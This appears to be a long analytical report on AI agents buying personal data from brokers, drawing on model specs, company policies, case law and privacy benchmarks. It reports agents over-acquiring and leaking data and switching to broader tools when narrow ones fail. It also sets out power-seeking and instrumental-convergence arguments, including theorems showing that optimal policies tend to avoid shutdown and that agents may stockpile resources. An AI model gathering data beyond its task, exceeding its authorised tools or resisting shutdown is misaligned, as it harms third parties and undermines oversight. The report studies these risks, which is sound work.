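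In this case the agent should ask. Asking takes one message, whereas the principal can't forget a home address after reading it. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, similarly told Grantham-Philips that a user can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" data the agent has already seen. The agent needn't ask before every purchase. A principal who has approved buying job histories for a list of sales leads has agreed to the next job history on that list, but not to the leads' home addresses.

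#### Whether anyone else's agreement matters

The seller gets $0.22 and the principal gets an address. The data subject, who lives there, takes no part in the sale but bears the risk that the buyer is dangerous.

A good argument against always requiring an agent to get the data subject's permission is that human buyers don't ask for it either. American law generally lets a sales manager buy a lead's phone number without the lead's consent, and it seems odd to hold the manager's software to a higher standard. Such a rule would also stop an agent from finding a missing relative or checking whether a contractor is real.

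The principal's agreement isn't necessarily enough, because principals can waive only their own privacy. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, described a version of this problem to Grantham-Philips: an agent that reads its user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it. A human buyer can also reconsider before paying. When an agent makes the purchase, the principal loses that chance unless someone has designed a replacement.

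The argument that an instruction and a budget authorise a purchase is strongest when the principal has asked for a particular kind of record and given a lawful reason, and the seller doesn't require a promise that only the principal can make. A request for a former colleague's current address, with a dollar to spend and a plausible explanation, comes close to meeting these conditions. The argument is much weaker when the agent has only a general task and some money left over.

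### How OpenAI's Model Spec treats purchases

OpenAI's *Model Spec* publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition covers spending and access in some detail, but mostly for tasks such as booking travel.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Its fixed "root" rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, then developers, then users. Text from a tool or a web page has no authority unless someone higher up has delegated it. A seller's response to an agent therefore can't authorise a purchase, even if it contains the words "buy the full report to continue". A skill file from Merit is harder to classify, because a principal who installs one may have delegated some authority to the instructions in it.

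#### The scope of autonomy

An agent must work within a scope of autonomy, the agreed limits on its sub-goals, tools, spending and side effects. The scope also sets when the agent must stop for approval. OpenAI mentions "data or access required" alongside time and money, so a principal could use the scope to limit the personal data an agent obtains. An agent that can't finish within its scope must ask for a wider one, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest.

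OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a semi-structured form that a platform can check and audit. Its example, called ScopeOfAutonomy, has five fields. A sales manager might fill them in like this:

| Field | Sales manager's entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Web search and Minerva | Whom the agent may look up |
| latest_time | Friday, 6 p.m. | How long it may keep the records |
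| max_cost | $100 | Whether it buys 20 profiles or 2,000 |
| tool_constraints | Use only employer and work email | What to do with the rest of each profile |
| additional_details | Leads for a trade fair; no home addresses | Anything the manager didn't think of |

None of the five fields is specifically for stating whose data the agent may buy or why, though the principal could put both in the free-text field. The maximum cost alone does little to limit how many people's data the agent can buy. OpenAI's example of a negotiated scope is a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000. At $0.27 a person, that would buy Minerva and Whitepages records on about 14,800 people.

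OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of approving everything. A manager who sees 370 requests to spend $0.27 each on data will probably stop reading them. One question about the kind of record and its purpose would get more attention.

#### Spending, accumulation and "resource acquisition"

OpenAI lists direct expenditure as a side effect, along with sending emails, deleting files and expanding access to data. It says agents should keep side effects small and in proportion to the task, prefer reversible actions, and limit disruption to the user "as well as non-users". The person whose record an agent might buy is usually a non-user, so this guidance gives the agent a reason to consider them. Buying a record is also hard to reverse, because a refund wouldn't erase what the buyer had learned.

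Another rule bars models from adopting goals of their own, and OpenAI gives "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as one example. The rule exempts anything strictly instrumental to following instructions. It doesn't stop an agent from buying a phone number that its principal wants, but it would stop the agent from buying 2,000 profiles in case they are useful for later tasks that nobody has assigned.

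OpenAI goes further by listing "resource acquisition" with hacking and deception as high-risk activities that an agent may not do unless its instructions explicitly authorise them. The passage doesn't define the term. The sensible reading is that a record bought and used for one assigned task is an ordinary expense, while a stock of records that could serve many tasks is a resource, so "here is $100 for research" doesn't authorise an agent to build a contact database. Requiring explicit permission to buy a single phone number seems excessive when other rules allow an agent to spend money on a trip. But if personal data never counted as a resource, there would be little reason for the rule on accumulation to mention data.

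#### The privacy rule and the 2026 edition

Under the 2025 edition's privacy section, models should not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. A model may give a public official's office phone number but not the official's personal one. This rule would normally cover a private person's home address, even if the agent paid for it. A work email address is easier to justify. The section mainly concerns what a model tells its user, so it applies less clearly to an agent that buys an income estimate, uses it to choose which leads to call first, and never shows it to anyone.

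OpenAI released a new edition on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two and found them similar in substance, but three changes matter here:

- OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, though an AI model consulted for the comparison thought it made no practical difference.
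- The model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent that may not buy home addresses therefore shouldn't have another agent buy them.
- OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information".

The change to side effects weakens the data subject's position, because a principal who tells an agent not to worry about side effects gives up a protection that partly belonged to other people. The root rules may make up for this, but their word "exposing" most naturally describes disclosure, and it's debatable whether an agent exposes a record by buying it for one principal.

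The new edition also pays more attention to context. In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, Loupia (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, where the model should leave out a pregnancy the user mentioned in another conversation. This protects someone who confided in the model, which a person in a broker's file has not done. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new value of "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. That might cover people in a broker's file, but it is much less specific than a spending limit.

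These are also descriptions of intended behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI still acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI adds controls outside the Spec for its always-on agents, called dots. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. A user could presumably write a rule against people-search purchases, but would first have to know that the agent might make them.

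### Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance against other values, such as access to information. It also asks Claude to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position. Such a professional stays within the authorised scope and doesn't harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

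This approach handles false certifications well. Claude should basically never lie to anyone, including a seller, so it shouldn't invent a permissible purpose. The outcome is less predictable for a truthful $0.22 address search, because two reasonable professionals could disagree about it. The constitution sets some firm protections against unlawful data collection that the businesses deploying Claude can't remove, but these protections cover Claude's users, and the person in the broker's file usually isn't one.

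Both companies also have usage policies, which bind their customers. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans aggregating, monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information "without their authorization", meaning that of the people concerned. Read literally, this rules out many purchases that US law allows. A recruiter whose agent combined candidates' home addresses, relatives and estimated incomes would need each candidate's permission.

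Anthropic's policy, in force since September 2025, bans collecting private information, including non-public contact details, "without permission". It doesn't specify whose permission counts. If the data subject must give permission, an agent running on Claude can rarely buy an unlisted mobile number. If the broker's permission is enough, the sale itself provides it, and the rule blocks almost no purchases. Anthropic also bans tracking someone's physical location without consent, which would cover repeated purchases of a phone's location data more clearly than a single address search.

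Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Under such a rule, an agent that couldn't find a phone number with its approved tools would report failure instead of trying an unapproved broker. The rule wouldn't help if the principal had approved the broker without thinking about what it sells. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to revise it to guide development from 2027.

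### Whose act the purchase is

American law tends to hold principals responsible for what their software does and puts less weight on whether they wanted it. Besides the federal rule on electronic agents, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, and New York has its own statute. Under the uniform act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or reviewed the terms.

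An electronic record binds a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments to the uniform act count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. The comments treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let programs act more autonomously and left courts room to adapt.

If a human assistant used a company card to buy a neighbour's file, the company could argue that the assistant had no authority to do so. It might still have to pay if it had led the seller to believe the assistant had authority, or if it knowingly kept the benefit. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. A person who argues that their AI agent wasn't supposed to buy the file may therefore have a weaker defence than an employer would. Few people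 will sue over $0.22, so the question will matter mainly when the data subject or a regulator complains.

A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

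Attribution is harder when liability depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs did only what their code determined. That approach doesn't transfer easily to an AI agent, because the principal didn't write it and its developer has never heard of the data subject. *Quoine* therefore offers little help with the curious property manager whose agent certified the wrong purpose.

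A principal's permission also doesn't bind the website where the agent acts. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The judge found that Amazon would probably show that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, in violation of federal and California computer-access laws. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit soon put the order on hold. The ruling is weak authority because it is preliminary and assesses only who is likely to win.

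A broker that quotes a price to any agent with a wallet has invited the purchase, so it would struggle to make Amazon's complaint. The risk is greater for a principal who already subscribes to a broker and gives an agent the password. TransUnion's subscriber terms, for example, don't allow customers to transfer their licence. A broker with such terms could argue that it agreed to let only the identified customer search its files, not the customer's software.

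## How much personal data a task needs

A principal can clearly authorise a purchase and still receive far more data than the task requires. For example, a sales manager who approves a Whitepages search for a lead's phone number may also get the lead's home address and the names of relatives.

### Necessity and appropriateness

Data minimisation, the duty that CalPrivacy enforced against LocateSmarter, limits what an organisation may collect, keep and disclose. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists it among the governing principles of data protection law. Which data are necessary depends on the purpose. For example, a courier needs a home address, but someone preparing a sales call doesn't.

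In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued for a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, under which people should gather and share information only in ways that fit the norms of the setting. In a medical setting, for example, patients can appropriately share details of their physical condition but not their salary (Zimmer 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*).

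Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, explain that five things describe a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a homeowner might give an address to a county office to register a deed. If a broker copies the address and sells it to a stranger's agent, the person and the information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the conditions all change. The new flow may still be acceptable, depending on who gains and who loses, how it affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the original setting. A house buyer who checks that the seller owns the property is using deed records much as intended, while a salesperson looking for a potential customer's home isn't.

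The two ideas can conflict because data minimisation takes the purpose as given, and a stalker does need the victim's address to find them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that Nissenbaum explicitly rejected definitions that equate privacy with secrecy or data minimisation in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn against treating the law as a substitute for norms. Someone may lawfully photograph a stranger on a train and still violate that person's privacy, and a lawful $0.22 data purchase could also violate someone's privacy.

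AI researchers often cite contextual integrity but then measure whether a task needed the data, a practice Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise. Most of the experiments below do this too, so they provide more evidence about whether the data was needed than about whether its flow was appropriate.

### Over-acquisition and leakage

An agent over-acquires when it obtains personal data outside the minimum scope, the smallest set of data that lets it complete the task correctly. It leaks when it discloses personal data to someone who shouldn't have it. If the sales manager's agent buys the whole Whitepages record but reports only the phone number, it has over-acquired without leaking. But the address and relatives are now in the agent's context, the text its model works from, and a later mistake or attack could release them.

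A lookup can also leak data through the request itself. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found that agents routinely put needless personal details into their tool requests, including health information in travel, workplace and financial queries. An agent that tells a broker it is looking for someone "who moved out after her divorce" may give the broker a fact it didn't have.

### How PrivacyPeek measures over-acquisition

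The most direct evidence on over-acquisition comes from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, who tested ten agents on 1,182 office tasks in 16 fields, such as healthcare, finance and customer support. There were no malicious users or compromised tools, and every task had a safe route to completion. The researchers fixed the minimum scope of each task in advance:

1. They wrote down the output or action that the task required.
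2. They recorded the sources, fields, time window and file format needed to produce it, and any confidentiality boundary.
3. For each item, they considered whether removing it would prevent correct completion. If it was useful only for confirmation or extra context, they left it out.
4. They checked that at least one route within the scope worked, then froze the scope before running any of the agents.

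The tasks cover seven kinds of over-acquisition:

| Behaviour | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an irrelevant file with an ordinary name | 217 | While checking a patient's glucose, the agent opens a staff roster and learns why a doctor is on medical leave |
| Opening an irrelevant file with a sensitive name | 158 | Asked for a glucose level, it opens a file of passwords |
| Opening another format of the same report | 145 | It opens the spreadsheet behind a loan report and finds an undisclosed offshore fund |
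| Fetching records from the wrong period | 138 | Asked for today's vital signs, it loads the patient's full history |
| Requesting excess fields | 218 | Asked for two laboratory values, it requests the whole patient record |
| Opening a source marked confidential | 163 | While reviewing a legal case file, it reads the judge's notes |
| Gathering evidence for a needless inference | 143 | Asked for a loyalty balance, it retrieves purchases that suggest a pregnancy |

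The excess-field cases most resemble buying from a broker. In the laboratory example, the agent can first see the record's field names without their contents. It can then request only the two laboratory values or use an asterisk to request everything, which also returns the patient's national identity number and home address.

The main measure is the content exposure rate, the share of all cases in which a tool returned at least one item that the researchers had listed as out of scope. An agent that refuses every task would score a perfect 0%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the helpful content exposure rate, which counts only completed tasks:

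Helpful content exposure rate = completed tasks with exposure ÷ all completed tasks

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had an exposure in 614 of the 1,182 cases (51.95%). Its helpful rate, the share of completed tasks that involved an exposure, was 53.91% (about 551 of 1,022).

### What the ten agents did

All ten agents over-acquired:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exposure rate | Exposure rate among completed tasks | Exposure rate with privacy instruction |
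|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | 7.61% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 13.29% | 6.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 17.21% | 9.98% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.53% | 18.36% | 19.36% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 22.51% | 11.77% |
| Qwen3 30B | 79.95% | 21.07% | 23.07% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% | 30.81% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 30.50% | 16.75% |
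| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 48.73% | 36.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | 53.91% | Not tested |

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to over-acquire more data. The rank correlation between the two was 0.818, where 1 means both measures rank the agents identically. This may be because an agent that struggles with its tools retrieves less of everything. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with well under half the exposure rate, so a capable agent doesn't have to over-acquire that much.

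In about a third of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 over-acquired but didn't reveal the sensitive information in its answer. Checking only its answers would have missed these cases, which made up nearly two-thirds of its exposures. The researchers then switched off its tools and asked a follow-up question about the sensitive information. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed it in 88% of the cases where it had over-acquired.

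The researchers told five of the agents never to expose personal data without explicit authorisation and listed protected categories such as health and financial records. This reduced exposure by between 3.73 and 12.69 percentage points, but each agent's rate stayed above half its original level. Less detailed instructions had a smaller effect. When the researchers only told Llama 3.3 70B to think about whether private information was involved, its rate fell from 29.44% to 22.93%, compared with 16.75% under the full instruction.

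Confidentiality labels often failed to help. In 44 cases, the sensitive text carried a warning such as "CONFIDENTIAL" and a ban on sharing it. Five agents had exposure rates at least 2.7 points higher in these cases than in the rest, and only two had rates more than two points lower. The researchers didn't run the same cases with and without labels, and a single case moves the rate by about 2.3 points, so these differences don't show that labels make agents worse. An agent also sees a label inside a document only after opening it, when it has already acquired the data.

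Zhang and colleagues used synthetic records, and the agents didn't buy anything. A price might make an agent more selective, though probably not when a whole record costs $0.22, the same as a single field. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. The exposure rates therefore don't predict how often a current agent would buy more data than it needs from a broker, but they show that agents can take unnecessary data even when a narrower request would have worked.

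### Where the excess data comes from

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) followed data through every stage of 62 tasks for a fictional user called Emma, checking her instructions, the agent's requests to tools, the tools' responses and the final output. For example, Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick, and the calendar and email tools also return details of her fertility treatment.

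Across seven models, 24% to 40% of final outputs leaked something, but 82% to 94% of scenarios involved a violation at an earlier stage. Most violations came from Emma's instructions, which contained more than the task needed, or from tools that returned too much. Fewer came from the agent's own requests, so not all of the violations count as poor choices by the agent. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, guaranteed the agent a narrower route in every case. The totals also depend on the scoring method. An AI judge found violations in 82% of GPT-5's scenarios, while keyword matching found them in 53%.

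*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data leakage from agents to third parties. In one example, a user wants to email a payment date and amount to an auditor, and the agent also sends the card number and security code. The researchers counted a field as necessary only if the agent couldn't fulfil the request without it, which is close to the removal test in PrivacyPeek. Of 2,337 paths from a data source to an outside recipient, 759 (32%) carried excess data. In the runs where this happened, about 80% of the transmitted fields were unnecessary.

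Lin and colleagues ran five agents on the same underlying model and found large differences in how often they sent excess data. Claude Code did so in 11.67% of runs and Codex in 33.60%. The software around a model controls how much retrieved material the agent keeps and forwards, so a developer may be able to reduce leakage without changing the model.

### Results from newer tests

Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacySkills*, tested a choice that an agent would often face before buying a record. In each of 55 tasks, the agent needed one missing fact and could get the same answer by asking the user, checking a public source or opening a confidential account. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, opened the confidential account in 30% of runs on average. When the user was unavailable, the figure rose to 45%, even though the public source still worked. Telling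 the agents that the task was urgent made almost no difference.

Labels were more useful in this experiment, where agents saw a rating of how intrusive each source was next to its description before choosing. Labels alone cut the confidential rate from 30% to about 23%, while an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source barely changed it. Using both cut it to 15%. A warning on a broker's listing might therefore work better than one inside the record, especially if the agent also has an instruction to act on it.

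Agents also use broader tools than they need when a narrow one fails. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 scenarios where either a narrow or a broad tool could do the job, but the narrow tools were made to fail temporarily. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only five scenarios, but in 35 others it switched to a broad tool after trying two narrow ones. An agent that gets an error from a free public register might similarly buy the data from a broker instead of trying again.

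The newest models still leak protected information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve combinations of models and agent software on 936 tasks. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates overstate leakage in ordinary work because the researchers kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. They also don't measure whether agents acquired more data than they needed. On average, the agents leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. Much of a people-search record also consists of ordinary-looking details, such as relatives' names, that an agent may not recognise as sensitive.

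### Checking a contractor's licence

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to confirm that a roofer called Luis Ortega holds a valid licence. This is a hypothetical example, since licensing boards and brokers differ in what they publish. Applying the removal test to each field gives three groups:

- **Needed:** a name or licence number that identifies the right person, the licence's current status, and the type of work it covers.
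- **Helpful but not needed:** Ortega's business address, past complaints and customer reviews.
- **Irrelevant:** his home address, relatives and estimated income.

Luis Ortega's date of birth is harder to classify. If the state has two roofers with that name, a date of birth could tell them apart. But a licence number could too, and the homeowner can ask him for it, so the agent doesn't need his date of birth.

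Suppose a broker sells licence status only as part of a full profile for $0.22. The agent may not need to buy anything, because it could look up the licence on the state board's website or suggest that the homeowner ask Ortega for proof. If either would work, buying the profile is over-acquisition.

If nothing else works, the agent can get the answer only by buying the profile. The home address is still outside the minimum scope, because the task requires only the licence status. The agent would get more than it needs because of how the broker packages its data, which is closer to the excessive tool responses that Ngong and colleagues found than to an agent choosing to make a broad request. An intermediary could buy the profile and pass on only the licence status, but the intermediary would then have the address.

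The agent should then tell the homeowner what else the record contains before buying it. The homeowner might reasonably decide to buy the record for a $30,000 roof but not for a $150 gutter repair. Sometimes it will be better to leave the question unanswered and hire someone else.

Contextual integrity gives a slightly different result for past complaints. They fail the removal test, but if the licensing board publishes them to help customers choose a contractor, a customer who reads them is using them as intended. The names of Ortega's relatives have nothing to do with hiring a roofer, even if they come free with the profile.

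### Deciding what is useful before looking

A serious objection is that nobody can know which data will be useful before seeing it. Zhang and colleagues could fix the minimum scope in advance because they had designed the tasks and knew where the answers were. An agent searching for a missing cousin can't predict whether an old address, a former employer or a relative's name will lead to the right person. If it buys too little, it may identify the wrong person or have to pay for several more searches.

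The objection is weaker when the question is specific. The homeowner knows before the search that licence status matters and that Ortega's income doesn't. Even when the agent is less sure, it can often ask the principal first, then check public sources, and then buy the narrowest record that might answer the question. Yang and colleagues similarly count choosing a broader tool as excessive if the agent hasn't ruled out a narrower one that is sufficient. Brokers could help by listing the fields in a record without revealing their contents, as the tools in PrivacyPeek do.

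Free sources should come first only when they reveal less. A free people-search page that shows Ortega's relatives is no better for his privacy than a paid one. Working in stages also has drawbacks. Three narrow purchases could cost more than one full record, and with each request another seller learns whom the agent is looking for. If the homeowner is asleep, waiting for a reply may delay the task until morning. That delay is minor when checking a roofer's licence, but it could matter in an urgent search for a missing person.

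Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for a workflow, not the agent, set its minimum scope with a privacy reviewer or another expert, and that people decide the ambiguous cases. A company can follow this advice for a task it repeats thousands of times, such as checking suppliers' licences. A homeowner has no privacy reviewer and will probably accept whatever default the agent's developer chose.

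For open-ended searches, the principal can approve purchases one stage at a time. The agent looking for the cousin might start with permission to buy past addresses, then explain why it needs relatives' names before buying those. If the principal asks only whether Ortega is "trustworthy", almost any record could seem relevant, so the agent should find out what the principal is worried about before buying anything.

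## Personal data as a resource that agents gather

An agent may also buy a record it doesn't need for its current task, because the record could be useful later. Researchers have argued since the 2000s that agents with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources such as money and computing power. If the argument extends to personal data, limits written to prevent careless purchases may not be enough.

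### Why agents with different goals might want the same things

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get more of both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks.

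Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. These things include many kinds of information as well as physical resources. Current phone numbers, for example, could help a sales agent, a debt collector's agent and an agent organising a school reunion.

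Bostrom also points out that information has no practical value if it will never change a decision, and that an agent may prefer to know less if learning takes time or storage. But if gathering more has no downside, even a small goal can lead an agent to keep gathering forever. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check that it had really made 32.

Even a small price can stop an agent from repeating lookups. Suppose it is 95% sure of an address, and a mistake would cost its principal $20. A second lookup that would catch any error is worth $1 (5% of $20), so the agent buys it for $0.22. If the agent is then 99% sure, a third lookup is worth only $0.20, so the agent doesn't buy it. At $0.05 a lookup, it would buy the third one too.

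### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number of points to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

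Power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from the state − reward for the starting state)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a small example, an agent can go left to state A, or right and then settle in either B or C. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states, two put the highest reward at A and four put it at B or C, so going right is optimal twice as often. The theorems extend this to more complicated environments with suitable symmetries. When one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with no options,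 so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents can observe only part of the situation in most real tasks. They only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent that already sees the complete state of its environment has nothing to learn from a data broker, so the theorems don't directly show that agents would buy information.

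*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that later work extended the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals. Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies a mistake.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Counting rearrangements of an agent's values also reveals little about what it will do. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of these crimes, but this doesn't make the crimes likely.

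In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis by proving that power is a convergent goal under several definitions, but also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. The thesis may therefore predict little about agents with no chance of near-absolute power, such as a sales agent with $100.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Buying a few hundred needless phone numbers requires a much weaker tendency, and Thorstad accepts that most people sometimes pursue money. The criticism is therefore compatible with agents gathering personal data on a small scale. But it does mean that predicting this behaviour requires evidence about how particular agents act, because the usefulness of the data isn't enough.

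### How useful a stock of personal data would be

Personal data has some of the properties of a good resource. A phone number can be reused, copying it takes almost no effort, and the same few kinds of details help an agent find or contact almost anyone. But unlike money, which can serve nearly any goal, each record is mainly useful for dealing with the person it describes.

Records also go out of date. One limitation of the Whitepages search, according to Playbooks, another site that lists Merit's skills, is that it can return old addresses for people who have recently moved. Other records were never right, such as the six different ages in one volunteer's Acxiom report. Errors make a record less useful to the buyer, but it can still cause harm. An agent looking for a debtor might send a collector to the debtor's old address, where someone else now lives.

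Low prices make it easy for an agent to stockpile personal data, but they also reduce its need to. For example, an agent might be able to buy 2,000 profiles today for $100 but expect to need only 100 of them next month. If it waits and buys just those 100, it pays $5 and gets fresher data. Buying early makes sense mainly if the agent expects to lose access, for example because the broker might close, the data subjects might have their records deleted, or the principal might refuse a later request. A budget that is about to expire is also a reason to buy early, because the agent would lose the unspent money anyway.

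### When a profitable purchase causes a net loss

An agent doesn't need any plan for later to buy too much. It can correctly pursue a goal that leaves out some of the costs. In the standard calculation, which Bostrom summarises, the value of information is the difference between two expected results:

Value of information = expected result of the best decision with it − expected result of the best decision without it

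An agent that considers only its principal's money buys data when this value exceeds the price. For example, a lookup with a 1% chance of saving the principal $100 is worth $1, so at the earlier Whitepages price of $0.44 the principal gains $0.56 on average.

Suppose the lookup also causes the data subject $2 of expected harm, as it would if one lookup in 100,000 led to $200,000 of harm. This figure is invented, and the real one would vary greatly with the buyer and the record. The principal gains $0.56, the seller gains at most $0.44, and the data subject loses $2, so together they lose at least $1. The agent doesn't count the $2, so it calculates that the purchase is worthwhile.

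If every lookup had the same odds, an agent with $100 could buy 227 lookups at $0.44 each and would cause $454 of expected harm. At $0.22 each, it could buy 454 and would cause $908. The principal's expected profit would rise from about $127 to $354, so the agent would appear to perform better.

Leaving out the $2 cost also changes which purchases look sensible. At a price of $0.44, the agent buys whenever the chance of saving $100 is above 0.44%. If it also had to count the $2, it would buy only when the chance was above 2.44%.

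*Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) proposes a similar rule for shopping agents that buy facts about products. The agent stops when another fact is worth less than its price or isn't worth bothering a human for. The rule is reasonable for the paper's example of a used car's service history, which the seller has chosen to offer for £0.25. Applied to records about people, it takes no account of the person described. It can also discourage an agent from asking its principal. If the agent values the principal's attention at $1 per interruption, it will buy a $0.44 lookup rather than ask whether the principal already has the number.

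### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a sales agent already has a lead's work email, which is all it needs, and still buys the lead's Whitepages record. It might have been careless and failed to notice that it had enough. It might have judged correctly that the record slightly improved the chance of a sale, while ignoring the cost to the lead. Or it might have bought the record for a future task. The receipt would be identical in each case, but other evidence could help:

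| Cause | What the agent does with the record | What should reduce these purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often ignores it, or buys it again | Checking what it already has before paying |
| A badly priced goal | Uses it in the present task | A higher price, or a charge for expected harm |
| Gathering for later use | Stores it and returns to it in another task | Deleting bought records after each task |

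A researcher could test this by giving an agent the same task under different conditions. If the agent buys more when it learns that the broker will close tomorrow, it is probably buying for future tasks. If it buys less when the price rises from $0.22 to $2, it is probably weighing costs against benefits. A careless agent's purchases should change less in either case. The causes can overlap, though, because an agent might stock up on data in pursuit of a goal that weighs costs badly. Buying the same data twice isn't always careless, since an agent may use a second broker's copy to check the first.

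Companies would need much of the same evidence to audit real purchases. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a firm whose trading agent buys data must know why the agent bought it and whether the data influenced an important decision. The paper suggests linking payment receipts to audit logs. An audit of personal data would also need to track each purchased record after the task ended, since an agent might not use it until weeks later.

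### What agents have done with money

The most relevant spending experiment is *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), which gave 12 models x402 wallets. The agents completed 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and answered 76 financial research questions using live data. They paid with real USDC.

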